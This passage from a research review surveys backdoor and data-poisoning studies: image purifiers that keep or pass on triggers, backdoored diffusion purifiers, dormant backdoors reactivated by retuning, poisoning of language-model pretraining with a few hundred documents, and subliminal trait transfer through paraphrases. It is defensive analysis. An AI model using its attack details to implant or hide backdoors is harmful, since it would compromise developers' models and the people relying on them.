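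Across these experiments, faint patterns with fine detail are the easiest to remove, at least when few images carry them. Plain patches, smooth patterns and realistic objects survive better, as denoising theory predicts. InvLBA's latent trigger probably belongs with the realistic objects, but its DataElixir results cannot confirm this.

### What clean accuracy reveals about leftover traces

Clean accuracy, like ASR, can show that a model has learned a trace, even when the original trigger no longer works well. A model that comes to recognise airplanes by a leftover pattern should do worse on ordinary airplanes, which don't have the pattern.

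The PureGen experiments contain an example of this, although the paper doesn't discuss it. With no defence and a pattern of 8/255, raising the poison rate from 1% to 10% lowered clean accuracy from 93.61% to 84.57%. The target class makes up a tenth of the test set, so the nine-point loss suggests the model had almost stopped recognising ordinary pictures of that class.

The heaviest JPEG compression in the study reduced this effect but did not remove it. JPEG is a good test case because it processes every image the same way and involves no randomness.

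| Largest change, share poisoned | Clean accuracy after JPEG | ASR after JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255, 1% | 87.76% | 1.82% |
| 16/255, 1% | 87.72% | 11.85% |
| 8/255, 10% | 84.66% | 16.95% |
| 16/255, 10% | 79.87% | 79.28% |

In the third row, accuracy is 3.1 points lower than in the first. If the whole loss falls on the target class, the model misses about an additional 31% of that class's ordinary pictures. Yet the original trigger succeeds only 17% of the time. The model may rely on the compressed form of the pattern more than the ASR suggests, and JPEG-compressed triggered images might activate the backdoor more often. Testing for a second backdoor this way would take little compute, since it needs no generative model and compression is almost instant.

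The same clue is harder to interpret when a purifier rewrites only part of the dataset. One version of PureGen purifies the half of the images with the highest energy scores. Raising the poison rate from 1% to 10% at 8/255 lowered its accuracy from 90.61% to 86.08%, although the ASR was only 6.47%. Poisoned images tend to have high scores, so this version probably rewrote most of the target class and less than half of the other classes. The model could then have learned to associate the soft look of purified images with the target class, without relying on any trace of the trigger.

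Unlearnable examples are designed to cause this loss of accuracy. The owner of a set of pictures adds small perturbations to all of them so that anyone who trains on them without permission gets a useless model. The usual explanation is that the model learns the perturbations as a shortcut to the labels and then fails on pictures without them. The accuracy still missing after purification may therefore indicate how much of the shortcut remains.

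Bhat and colleagues tried one such method, the Neural Tangent Generalization Attack (NTGA), on CIFAR-10. Without purification, accuracy was 11.49%, just above the 10% expected by chance. PureGen's energy-based purifier raised it to 85.22%, and its diffusion purifier raised it to 83.48%. Avatar, a diffusion purifier designed for this purpose, reached 86.22%, and JPEG compression reached 79.22%.

So purification undoes most of the protection, but perhaps not all of it. The same two PureGen purifiers gave accuracies of 92.92% and 90.99% in the main Narcissus test, where 99% of the images were clean before purification. The gap of about 7.5 points could be what is left of the shortcut. It could also come from differences in training, because Bhat and colleagues took several of the comparison figures from the Avatar paper and did not study this kind of attack in detail. They chose not to because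 artists and others may have good reasons to protect their work.

Mendata provides a more sensitive test. Huang and colleagues used it to remove Radioactive Data, a marking scheme that lets owners detect whether someone has trained on their images. For each class, the owner picks a random direction in feature space and changes some images slightly so that their features move that way. Training on these images should shift the model's weights for that class slightly in the same direction. The owner then measures the alignment and calculates how likely it would be by chance.

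With 10% of the images in CIFAR-100 marked and no purification, the owner detected the marks in all 20 trained models. After purification with Mendata, using a clean reference set of about a tenth of the data, the owner still detected them in four of 20. The test's threshold allows one false alarm in 20 models on average, and four or more false alarms would occur less than 2% of the time. On Tiny ImageNet, Mendata reduced detections from 19 of 20 to eight, which was no better than random noise did. The purified marks therefore still had a measurable effect on the model's weights in some runs.

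The marks covered far more images than a typical clean-label attack would, and a slight shift in the weights falls far short of a working backdoor. But a similar test could help find second backdoors, because a tester who knows the poison could check whether a model's weights have shifted towards the poison's traces without first finding a working trigger.

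## When the purifier's own model is poisoned

A generative purifier restores the features it learned as natural during training. If its training images contained the trigger, it may restore the trigger too.

Suppose the diffusion model in the white-patch example was trained on the poisoned dataset itself. The attacker put the square on 5,000 of the 45,000 images from the other nine classes, so about one bird picture in nine has it. The prior odds against the square are therefore only 8 to 1, while the noised pixels of a patched bird give odds of about 5 × 10²¹ to 1 in favour of it, so an ideal denoiser would almost always keep the square. For an unpatched bird, the pixels are equally strong evidence against a square, so the denoiser would not add one. A model trained on clean photographs can learn that such squares practically never occur, which may outweigh the evidence from a patched bird's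 pixels.

In theory, a low poison rate gives little protection. Even if only one picture in 10,000 had the square, an ideal model would restore it, because the evidence in the pixels would easily outweigh the prior odds. Real networks are imperfect and may never learn such a rare pattern well enough to restore it.

### DataElixir with a poisoned diffusion model

Zhou and colleagues trained DataElixir's diffusion model on CIFAR-10 images poisoned by BadNets, the white-square attack, and used it to clean a dataset containing the same trigger. The trigger then succeeded 99.76% of the time, compared with 0.73% when the diffusion model was trained on clean images.

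DataElixir still detected 85.48% of the poisoned images. An ideal denoiser would have kept the square in nearly all of them, so DataElixir would have detected almost none. The trained model must therefore have lost or distorted the square in most images at some point during the five rounds.

At the paper's standard poison rate of 10%, DataElixir missed about 726 of 5,000 poisoned images, compared with 30 when it used a clean diffusion model. Many of the 726 probably kept the trigger at full strength, because DataElixir leaves an image unchanged if its predicted label stays the same. The backdoor may therefore come mainly from poisoned images that DataElixir never changed. The experiment shows that the original backdoor survived, but it did not include purified triggers, which could have revealed a second backdoor.

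The same diffusion model worked well against four attacks it had not seen in training, with an ASR between 0.71% and 1.54%. Zhou and colleagues also checked whether it had added the BadNets trigger, a white square, to these four datasets. The square succeeded only 0.50% to 0.71% of the time, no more than ordinary errors would produce. The classifiers therefore had no BadNets backdoor, but the purifier could still have drawn squares, because after DataElixir's relabelling they would not have predicted any particular class.

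### PureGen and PureVQ-GAN trained on poisoned images

PureGen held up much better. Bhat and colleagues normally train its purifiers for CIFAR-10 on 70,000 separate pictures from ImageNet. For this test, they poisoned the purifiers' training data with the Narcissus patterns for all ten classes at once. Each cell below gives the average ASR over the ten target classes, then the highest ASR for any one class, both in per cent.

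| Pattern in purifier's data | Pattern in classifier's data | Diffusion | Energy-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8/255 | 2.62 / 12.70 | 1.60 / 2.82 |
| 8/255 | 8/255 | 1.65 / 2.87 | 1.55 / 2.87 |
| 16/255 | 8/255 | 1.57 / 2.79 | 1.28 / 3.43 |
| None | 16/255 | 4.61 / 12.86 | 8.73 / 23.05 |
| 8/255 | 16/255 | 4.79 / 10.53 | 5.35 / 12.05 |
| 16/255 | 16/255 | 2.90 / 6.11 | 17.73 / 44.15 |

The one clear exception is the energy-based purifier when both datasets carried the 16/255 patterns. Its average ASR rose from 8.73% to 17.73%. The purifier may have learned to give patterned images a low energy, in which case lowering the energy would no longer remove the pattern. But the results vary widely between classes. Treating the ten classes as independent gives the 9-point increase a standard error of about 5 points, so it could partly be chance.

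After the diffusion purifier was trained on the 16/255 patterns, the ASR of the 16/255 attack fell from 4.61% to 2.90%, but the classifier's clean accuracy also fell, from 90.31% to 83.74%. The poisoned purifier may have been worse at restoring images. It may also have learned to add altered versions of the patterns to clean images, and the classifier may have come to rely on them. Testing the classifier with purified triggers might show whether this happened.

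Branch and colleagues trained PureVQ-GAN on the same poisoned CIFAR-10 images that it then cleaned, and report an ASR of 1.64% against Narcissus in this set-up. They argue that the purifier learns what natural images look like from the 99% of its training images that are clean. However, a large clean majority did not protect DataElixir, and PureVQ-GAN's training also rewards accurate copies of every training image, including the poisoned ones. Since JPEG compression stops this version of Narcissus nearly as well, the low ASR is weak evidence that the purifier had not learned the trigger pattern.

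### Why DataElixir failed and PureGen mostly did not

The two experiments differ in several ways, and nobody seems to have varied these one at a time.

A generative model can probably learn the crisp BadNets square more easily than the faint Narcissus patterns. This fits with PureGen's one failure, which came with the stronger patterns.

The poison rate in the dataset to be cleaned also differed, at 10% for DataElixir's standard attacks and 1% for PureGen's. Even an unpoisoned energy-based purifier left traces that a classifier learned when 5,000 images carried them, but not when 500 did. A poisoned PureGen purifier could therefore preserve much more of a pattern than the ASR at 1% suggests. Bhat and colleagues call the purifiers' own training data "fully poisoned", meaning that the poison covered all classes, which leaves the share of poisoned images unclear.

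DataElixir also depends on the purifier to correct the labels, so if the purifier restores the square, the poison can remain at full strength. PureGen rewrites every image and can still weaken a pattern that it doesn't fully remove.

Finally, PureGen's purifiers had to learn ten patterns, while each attack on the classifier used only one. They may have learned each pattern less well than a purifier trained on a single trigger would, so poisoning all classes at once could be a milder test than using a single trigger, though it sounds harsher.

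### Learning a trigger from generated images

Experiments on image generation show more clearly how the poison rate matters. In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models in the usual way on images poisoned by BadNets. In one case, they poisoned 10% of the data and prompted the model for the target class, garbage trucks. The trigger appeared in 73.4% of the generated images, although only about half of the training images with that prompt contained it. In 19.4% of the generated images, the trigger appeared on an actual garbage truck. No training image combined the two, so the model had learned to add the trigger to new content.

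Pan and colleagues then trained classifiers entirely on generated images. The table compares these classifiers' ASRs with those of classifiers trained on the original poisoned data. BadNets-1 and BadNets-2 are different triggers, and WaNet warps the image slightly.

| Dataset and trigger | 1% poisoned: original → generated | 5% poisoned: original → generated |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, BadNets-1 | 87.1% → 0.7% | 99.4% → 55.6% |
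| ImageNette, BadNets-2 | 64.6% → 1.4% | 96.3% → 10.4% |
| ImageNette, WaNet | 95.7% → 1.7% | 99.8% → 3.4% |
| Caltech15, BadNets-1 | 95.5% → 1.3% | 99.8% → 9.6% |
| Caltech15, BadNets-2 | 83.0% → 47.7% | 95.9% → 64.8% |
| Caltech15, WaNet | 90.0% → 29.6% | 99.8% → 52.4% |

At a 1% poisoning rate, most generated images with a trigger also show the object named in the prompt, so their labels are correct and the trigger is a weak cue. From about 5%, more of them show the wrong object, as in dirty-label poisoning.

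The classifier saw no original images, so where the backdoor survived, the classifier must have learned it from the generator's copies of the trigger. This is good evidence that a generative model can pass on a trigger through its output. But a purifier starts from an existing image rather than pure noise, so the rates may be quite different for purification.

### A purifier altered on purpose

An attacker can also publish a diffusion model built to fail on a chosen trigger. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes one such attack, DIFF2. The altered model purifies most images normally, but when an image contains the trigger, the purified version misleads the classifier, even though the classifier itself has no backdoor. In the main version, the trigger is a pattern designed to fool classifiers, and the altered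 model preserves it where an ordinary purifier would remove it.

On CIFAR-10, trigger images received the attacker's chosen label 78.4% of the time with the altered purifier and 10.4% with an ordinary one. Accuracy on clean images barely changed, from 89.2% with the ordinary purifier to 89.0% with the altered one. On images modified by a standard attack without the trigger, it fell from 86.3% to 84.5%. A defender who checked only these two accuracies would probably notice nothing wrong.

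DIFF2 also undermines certified defences that use a diffusion model to denoise inputs. At one certification radius, the share of trigger images correctly classified with a guarantee fell from 59.8% to 8.7%. For clean images, the share fell only from 61.4% to 59.8%.

The attacker doesn't need to publish a model. Li and colleagues also started with a clean diffusion model and poisoned only the images used to fine-tune it. With 0.3% of these images poisoned, 41.5% of trigger images received a wrong label, and with 1% poisoned, 74.9% did. With an ordinary purifier, the figure was 11.6%. A trigger designed for this attack can therefore work even when 99% of the fine-tuning images are clean.

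These experiments concern defences at inference. To attack dataset purification, someone would also have to put the trigger in the classifier's training data. If the purifier preserved the trigger, the original backdoor would survive. A second backdoor could arise instead if the purifier turned one pattern into another. Li and colleagues tried something similar with a plain 5-by-5 patch, which the altered purifier turned into a misleading perturbation. The attack succeeded 73.8% of the time, but clean accuracy fell to 80.6%, which a defender might notice. Nobody seems to have tried either approach on training data.

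### Choosing and checking a purifier

The most realistic danger is that a defender trains the purifier on the same dataset it is meant to clean. Defenders may be tempted to do this with specialised images such as medical scans, for which there may be no suitable public model. The purifier's training data then includes any trigger in the dataset, so the attacker needs no extra access.

Downloading a purifier avoids this overlap but requires trust in whoever published it. Downloading is attractive because training can take a lot of computing time. Li and colleagues give the example of a diffusion model for bedroom pictures that took over two weeks to train on eight GPUs. They also cite the discovery of more than 100 malicious models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. That makes a supply-chain attack plausible, but it doesn't show that anyone has released a backdoored purifier. Recent work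 still relies on this trust. For SemPurify, Yu and colleagues use a downloaded restoration model without training it further, and they explicitly assume that their image-tagging model is trustworthy.

Bhat and colleagues consider it unlikely that an attacker could poison both a separate purifier dataset and the classifier's data. Poisoning both would be easier if the defender collected them from the web, where one attacker could place the same trigger in many images.

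Zhou and colleagues recommend using diffusion models from trusted sources or, failing that, training one on data from diverse untrusted sources. The aim is to avoid having the same trigger in both the diffusion model's training data and the data being purified. DataElixir performs almost as well when the two datasets differ. With a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, its ASR stayed between 0.56% and 0.82% for five attacks, and accuracy was at most 1.2 points lower than with a model trained on clean CIFAR-10. The ImageNet version is also a fairer test, because clean CIFAR-10 contains the originals of the poisoned images. Bhat and colleagues call a purifier trained on those originals a "cheating" baseline.

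Mixing sources may only dilute a shared trigger, though, and DIFF2 worked when just 0.3% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested the advice directly. The closest is the PureVQ-GAN experiment, which did the opposite by training the purifier on the dataset it cleaned.

A defender can also check a purifier before using it. Li and colleagues add heavy noise to clean images, denoise them with the purifier and classify the results. An altered purifier tends to reproduce its trigger, so the predictions concentrate on the attacker's label. In a trial with ten ordinary and ten altered models, the check clearly exposed attacks that targeted a chosen label, but the two groups' results overlapped when the attack aimed only to cause errors. The check would miss a purifier that adds a plain white square, because a clean classifier ignores the square. DataElixir's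 victim model responds to the square, so using that model as the classifier might help, but this is untested.

Pan and colleagues suggest running existing poison detectors on generated images, where triggers are often more common than in the training data. For one trigger on 1% of CIFAR-10, this raised a detector's AUC from 0.801 to 0.951, but on ImageNette only from 0.553 to 0.581. The method needs a model that can generate realistic pictures from scratch, and PureGen's specialised diffusion model cannot.

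Li and colleagues also tried defences that leave the altered purifier in place. Limiting how far the purifier could change an image left the attack's success rate at 85.6%. Training the classifier to resist adversarial images cut the success rate of targeted attacks to 8–12%, but it rose to 20–37% when the attacker adapted.

Another option is to recover the trigger from the model. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) does this for backdoored image generators, not purifiers. It also shows how to strengthen a known trigger so that it works as well after five epochs of backdoor training as the original did after 100. A check that uses only the original trigger could therefore miss a backdoor that a model has learned weakly.

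## Dormant backdoors in repaired models

A model with a low ASR can still contain a backdoor that returns after a little more training. The best evidence comes from model repair, which edits a backdoored model's weights. Repaired models are only an analogy for models trained on purified data, because they learned the full-strength trigger before the repair, whereas the latter may have been exposed to only faint traces of it.

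### Relearning from a few poisoned images

*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) tested repaired models with its Retuning Attack. The researchers implanted backdoors in CIFAR-10 classifiers by poisoning 5% of the training data, or about 2,500 images, then repaired them with five published methods. ANP prunes suspicious neurons, while I-BAU, FT-SAM and FST fine-tune the model in different ways. BTI-DBF reconstructs the trigger and trains the model to ignore it.

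Min and colleagues then trained each repaired model for five epochs on 1,000 images, at most ten of them poisoned. They did the same with two controls. One was a model never trained on poisoned data. The other had gone through "exact purification", in which the defender fine-tunes the backdoored model on images that carry the real trigger and correct labels. In practice, defenders can't do this because they don't know the trigger.

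The table gives the average ASR over four attacks before retuning, then the ASR for each attack after retuning. Column headings give the number of poisoned images in the retuning set.

| Model | Before, average | BadNets (5) | Blended (1) | SSBA (10) | LC (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.7% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Exact purification | 1.3% | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
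| ANP | 1.5% | 100% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 100% | 100% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.2% | 97.9% |
| FST | 0.7% | 100% | 99.9% | 85.5% | 90.4% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 100% | 99.8% | 68.6% | 100% |

Before retuning, the FST models had the same average ASR as the model never trained on poisoned data. After retuning, their ASR was between 85% and 100%, so the original test did not detect the very large difference between them and that model.

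The backdoor didn't always return. When the original attack had poisoned only 1% of the data, retuning a model repaired with ANP raised the Blended attack's ASR from 0.3% to 0.8%. On a larger network, ResNet-50, I-BAU kept the BadNets attack's ASR to 17.9%.

The test also has to use few poisoned images. Min and colleagues warn that using ten BadNets images instead of five would have greatly raised the ASR of a clean model too. The test would then partly measure how easy the trigger is to learn from scratch.

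### Why the backdoor returns

Min and colleagues attribute the fast relearning to the repaired model's weights remaining close to the backdoored model's. They mixed the two sets of weights in different proportions and measured the ASR of each mixture. For the ordinary repair methods, the ASR rose above 20% once the backdoored model supplied more than about half of the mixture. After exact purification, it stayed low until the backdoored model supplied over 80%.

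Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), tries to push the repaired model further from the backdoored one. Like BTI-DBF, it trains on images with a reconstructed trigger and correct labels. But it calculates each update at a point partway back towards the backdoored model, where the backdoor is stronger, then applies it to the current model.

In the table's setting, PAM left an average ASR of 2.2% before retuning and 4.6% afterwards. Clean accuracy was 92.7%, about two points lower than before the repair. A larger step back towards the backdoored model gave more protection. For the Blended attack, the ASR after retuning was 33.3% with a step of 0.1, 10.1% with 0.3 and 2.7% with 0.5. Without this step, combining BTI-DBF's reconstructed triggers with FT-SAM left the ASR after retuning at 92% or more for all four attacks. These results support the explanation better than the mixing experiment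 alone, because changing the distance changed the outcome.

PAM did much worse when Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) later tested it against ten attacks on CIFAR-10 in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*. Retuning raised the average ASR after PAM from 12.9% to 45.2%. The rate reached 82.5% for Refool, which uses reflections as triggers, and 72.7% for Narcissus. They attribute such failures to the reconstructed triggers, which are inaccurate when the trigger's features overlap with those of ordinary images.

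The two studies' results differ even for BadNets. After retuning, Min and colleagues measured an ASR of 100% for ANP and 3.9% for PAM, while Zhu, Wei and colleagues measured 3.6% and 58.1%. Heavier pruning in the later study may explain the difference for ANP, which lowered clean accuracy by about 4 points there and only 0.3 in the earlier study. A relearning result therefore applies to a particular repaired model, and may not hold for the repair method in general.

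Zhu, Wei and colleagues also propose their own method, BI-BAU, which trains the model on images altered to resemble the backdoor's features while keeping their original content. After retuning, the average ASR was 12.5%, close to the 10.0% for exact purification, but clean accuracy fell by about six points.

Even exact purification failed against Refool, with an attack success rate of 70.8% after retuning. Some of the backdoor may have survived, or the model may have learned such a natural-looking trigger from the retuning images alone. Zhu, Wei and colleagues report that clean models generally resist retuning, but their main comparison doesn't include a clean model, so it can't show which explanation is correct for Refool.

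### Changing the trigger instead of the model

Retuning requires access to the model's weights, which an attacker often lacks. Min and colleagues also trained a small network to add faint changes to triggered images, so that a repaired model would respond to the images as its retuned version does. These changes raised the ASR by an average of 66 percentage points. Changes designed for one repair method still achieved an average ASR of 32.1% against models repaired with other methods.

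An early version of this attack also fooled clean models, so it was partly an ordinary attack on inputs. Min and colleagues then penalised input changes that fooled a model repaired by exact purification. The final version worked on repaired models but had little effect on clean ones. If the two kinds of model had responded alike, the penalty would have left few changes that fooled the repaired models.

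In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) looked for a single small change to the trigger that works on all images. They tested seven attacks and six repair methods on CIFAR-10. After repair, the original triggers had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 17.0%. The modified triggers reached 93.9% when the attacker knew the model's weights and 59.9% when the attacker could only query the model.

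These figures look alarming, but the same method also worked well on models that had never had a backdoor:

| Network and dataset | Weights known: clean model | Weights known: repaired model | Queries only: clean model | Queries only: repaired model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 93.9% | 57.0% | 59.9% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8% | 71.0% | 14.0% | 40.8% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.3% | 67.1% | 50.9% | 61.8% |
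| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8% | 85.2% | 43.6% | 51.0% |

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the old backdoor adds only 9 points to the attack's success when the attacker knows the model's weights and 3 points when the attacker uses queries. Most of the attack's success in these tests would have been possible without any backdoor. The Tiny ImageNet results are better evidence of a dormant backdoor, because the old backdoor adds 31 and 27 points.

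*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) tests its own repair method with a query-based reactivation attack on traffic signs. The ASR stayed below 50% in half of the scenarios. The clean baseline matters here too, because those rates may be no higher than a clean model's. Zhu, Liang and Wu measured 50.9% for a clean model in their traffic-sign experiment, although the two attacks may differ.

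An attacker can also design a backdoor to stay dormant at first. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describes a clean-label attack with camouflage that suppresses the trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) stays low until the camouflage is removed by machine unlearning, which makes a model forget selected training data. A purifier that erased the camouflage but not the trigger might have the same effect, though this is untested.

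### Measuring what remains inside the model

Zhu, Liang and Wu also tried to measure a dormant backdoor directly. Their backdoor existence coefficient compares the internal activity of three models on triggered images: the original backdoored model, its repaired version and a clean model. In each layer, they select the neurons that respond most strongly to the trigger in the backdoored model, and compare the activity of these neurons across the models. The coefficient is

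average over layers of (R − C) / (1 − C)

Here R is the similarity between the repaired and backdoored models, and C is the similarity between the clean and backdoored models. A score of 0 means the repaired model is no more similar to the backdoored model than the clean model is, and a score of 1 means its activity matches the backdoored model's.

Many repaired models had high coefficients despite a low ASR. Models repaired with FST had notably high coefficients, perhaps because FST resets the final layer and leaves much of the earlier processing in place. For most attacks, backdoors were easier to reactivate in models with higher coefficients when the attacker knew the weights.

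Part of the high score may arise because a repaired model starts from the backdoored model's weights, so the same neuron probably has a similar role in both. Nothing makes the neurons in a separately trained clean model follow the same order. The coefficient could therefore count some ordinary similarity as a remaining backdoor.

The coefficient also does not always match relearning speed. Zhu, Wei and colleagues used a rescaled version, in which higher values still indicate that more of the backdoor remains. For BadNets, the repair method SAU scored 0.17 and ANP scored 0.62. Retuning raised the ASR to 96.9% after SAU but only 3.6% after ANP, the reverse of the order expected from the coefficients.

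### Strengthening a backdoor before repair

An attacker who expects a repair could try to make the backdoor strong enough to survive it. *Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests this against its own repair method for language models, ProtoPurify. The method takes many pairs of models that differ only in whether they have a backdoor, subtracts one model's weights from the other's in each pair, and averages the differences into a "prototype" of a backdoor. It then weakens the parts of a suspect model's weight changes that resemble the prototype.

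In the adaptive test, the attacker identifies these parts and amplifies them in advance. On an emotion classification task, amplifying them by a factor of 1.5 cut clean accuracy to 48.3%, compared with 93.8% for the ordinary backdoored model. A factor of 2 made the model's output incoherent. Chen and colleagues therefore ran the full test with a factor of 1.2. The table shows the average ASR over four attacks.

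| Attacker's knowledge | Task | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method only | Emotion | 73.5% | 8.6% |
| Method only | Film-review sentiment | 86.9% | 11.1% |
| Method and exact prototype | Emotion | 82.9% | 7.8% |
| Method and exact prototype | Film-review sentiment | 94.3% | 8.0% |

Knowing the exact prototype didn't help the attacker. Chen and colleagues conclude that strong amplification ruins the model and that ProtoPurify neutralises mild amplification. However, their attacker only amplified the backdoor. An attacker could instead train a backdoor whose weight changes differ from the prototype, so that the repair would leave them in place.

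Attackers who poison data may not face the same trade-off. Amplifying weights directly can disrupt the model's other behavior, but a model that trains on a stronger trigger can adjust its other weights to stay accurate. In the PureGen experiments, a stronger pattern on more images overwhelmed the purifiers.

Chen and colleagues didn't test whether repaired models relearn the backdoor quickly. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, tested this for other methods that edit the weights of language models. They studied adapters, small sets of extra weights that customise a model. Several methods cut the ASR to zero, but one epoch of training on five poisoned samples brought it back to between 92% and 100%.

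After a second epoch, even the base model, which had never been trained on poisoned data, reached 100%. An adapter trained on ordinary, harmless data reached only 41.7%. The choice of clean model can therefore change the result greatly, so a fair comparison needs a clean model with similar training.

### A relearning test for purified data

Nobody seems to have measured how quickly models trained on purified data learn a backdoor. The test would use the two models from the comparison table for second backdoors, one trained on purified poisoned data and the other on purified clean data. The tester would train both on the same few poisoned images and record the ASR after each epoch. If the first model learned the backdoor faster, it had probably already learned something about the trigger from the purified data.

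To test for the original backdoor, the tester would use images with the unpurified trigger, labelled with the target class. To test for a second backdoor, the tester would purify these images first. The retuning set should then also contain correctly labelled purified images without a trigger, so that the look of purified images doesn't itself become a cue.

The tester should start with one poisoned image and add more until the model trained on purified clean data also begins to learn the backdoor. The most informative results come just below that point. The tester should repeat this with several pairs of models. Each retuning run takes little compute compared with purification, since Min and colleagues needed only 1,000 images and five epochs.

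Slower learning could also be a sign that the model has learned to ignore traces of the trigger. Exact purification trains a model on triggered images with correct labels, as successful relabelling does when traces remain. In the first table, models repaired by exact purification had a lower ASR after retuning than the clean model for two of the four attacks. A model trained on DataElixir's output might likewise relearn the backdoor more slowly than its clean counterpart.

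The effect may well be smaller in models trained from scratch on purified data than in repaired models. Training from scratch doesn't start near a backdoored model's weights, so Min and colleagues' explanation for fast relearning doesn't apply. These models can relearn faster only if they learned useful features from the purified images.

If it did, the main danger would be to developers who later fine-tune the model on outside data, because a handful of poisoned images in that data might be enough to create a working backdoor. The test could also help explain DataElixir's low but elevated ASR on purified triggers. Damage from purification would affect both models, so it wouldn't by itself make one learn the backdoor faster.

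## Text training data after filtering and paraphrasing

Developers clean text for language models by filtering out suspicious documents, paraphrasing them, or having another model write replacements. Experiments show that an original trigger can still work after cleaning, and that a model that rewrites text can pass on a trait of its own, such as a fondness for dolphins, which then appears without any trigger. Nobody seems to have shown that ordinary cleaning turns an attacker's trigger into a new one and so creates a second backdoor.

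### What can remain of a trigger

The simplest text trigger is an unusual word. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) tests a rewriting defence against several attacks, one of which inserts the invented word "BadMagic" at random places. The defence instructs a language model to rephrase each query without its malicious intent, but a meaningless word carries no intent. A paraphraser might keep such a word because it looks like a name, which would leave the trigger at full strength.

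A trigger can also be a style, such as clipped or old-fashioned phrasing. A paraphraser tends to replace that style with its own, but it may keep the order of ideas or the choice of examples. The hardest trace to find is a statistical pattern, such as a slight change in how often certain words or numbers appear. A reader would see nothing odd in any one sample, but training combines evidence from thousands. As with images, the model can learn the trace only if it is consistent and predicts the output.

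### What a 99% filter leaves behind

Filtering doesn't weaken the triggers in the poisoned documents it misses, so any of these documents can still help implant the original backdoor. The number of missed documents matters more than one might expect.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The backdoor worked if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

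The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens (words or pieces of words).

Suppose a filter catches 99% of poisoned documents and misses the rest at random. If the attacker supplies 250, two or three remain, far fewer than the 100 that failed in the study. For 250 to remain, the attacker must supply 25,000, a hundred times as many. At the average length in the study, these contain 42 million tokens, or 0.016% of the largest model's training data. But if the constant-number result holds for larger models, the attacker won't need more documents as training sets grow.

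The filter's misses may not be random, however. An attacker who can test documents against the filter could submit many variations on one that passes, and the 99% figure would then be a poor guide to how many get through. Gibberish should be easy to filter because it looks nothing like ordinary text, and poisoned documents that read normally would be a harder test.

The gibberish backdoor is also about as simple as a backdoor can be. Souly and colleagues tried two others, one that switches a model from English to German and one that makes a fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests. The success of both again depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the training data. However, the figure of 250 comes from the gibberish test. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

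Searching for a suspicious phrase may not help either. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) taught language models a secret that never appeared in their training text, with less than 0.005% of tokens poisoned. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites work showing that poisoned content can get through realistic pipelines for collecting web text.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

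A developer can have a model generate new documents instead of filtering existing ones. If that model has a backdoor, ordinary queries should rarely activate it, so most of the output should look clean. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) studies attacks that spread through generated data and measures the share of generated samples that contain the poisoning content. But this measure would miss subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from data that contain no reference to it.

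Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025. They gave a "teacher" model a prompt saying it loved owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and filtered out any references to the trait. They then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the numbers. The student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). Broadly harmful behaviour also passed from teacher to student through number lists, even after Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with negative associations.

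The effect is most reliable when teacher and student share a base model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem by Cloud and colleagues that helps to explain this. If the two models start from the same weights, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the text is about. The theorem covers only a single step.

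Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that a prompt such as "You love cats" shifted the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and that the student learned a similar shift. Undoing the student's shift removed over half of its trait. Different models represent the same idea in different directions, which would explain why a shift learned from one model's numbers has little effect in another.

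### Paraphrases that add a trait

Gisler and colleagues tested a procedure much closer to purification. They prompted GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal and had it faithfully paraphrase 1,000 sentences. They discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning. If the original sentence was unrelated to animals, they also discarded paraphrases containing words associated with the chosen animal. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 paraphrases. For comparison, they fine-tuned another model on paraphrases that GPT-4.1 nano wrote without the prompt.

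The table shows how many percentage points more often the first model named the animal as its favourite.

| Animal | Sentences unrelated to animals | Sentences hostile to the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 | 18.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 | 12.8 |
| Owl | 3.6 (not significant) | Not tested |
| Elephant | 2.6 | Not tested |
| Wolf | 2.1 | Not tested |

A student trained on a prompted model's paraphrases of sentences calling dolphins vicious bullies still became fonder of dolphins. The unprompted model's paraphrases of the same sentences had no significant effect, so repeated mentions of dolphins don't explain the change.

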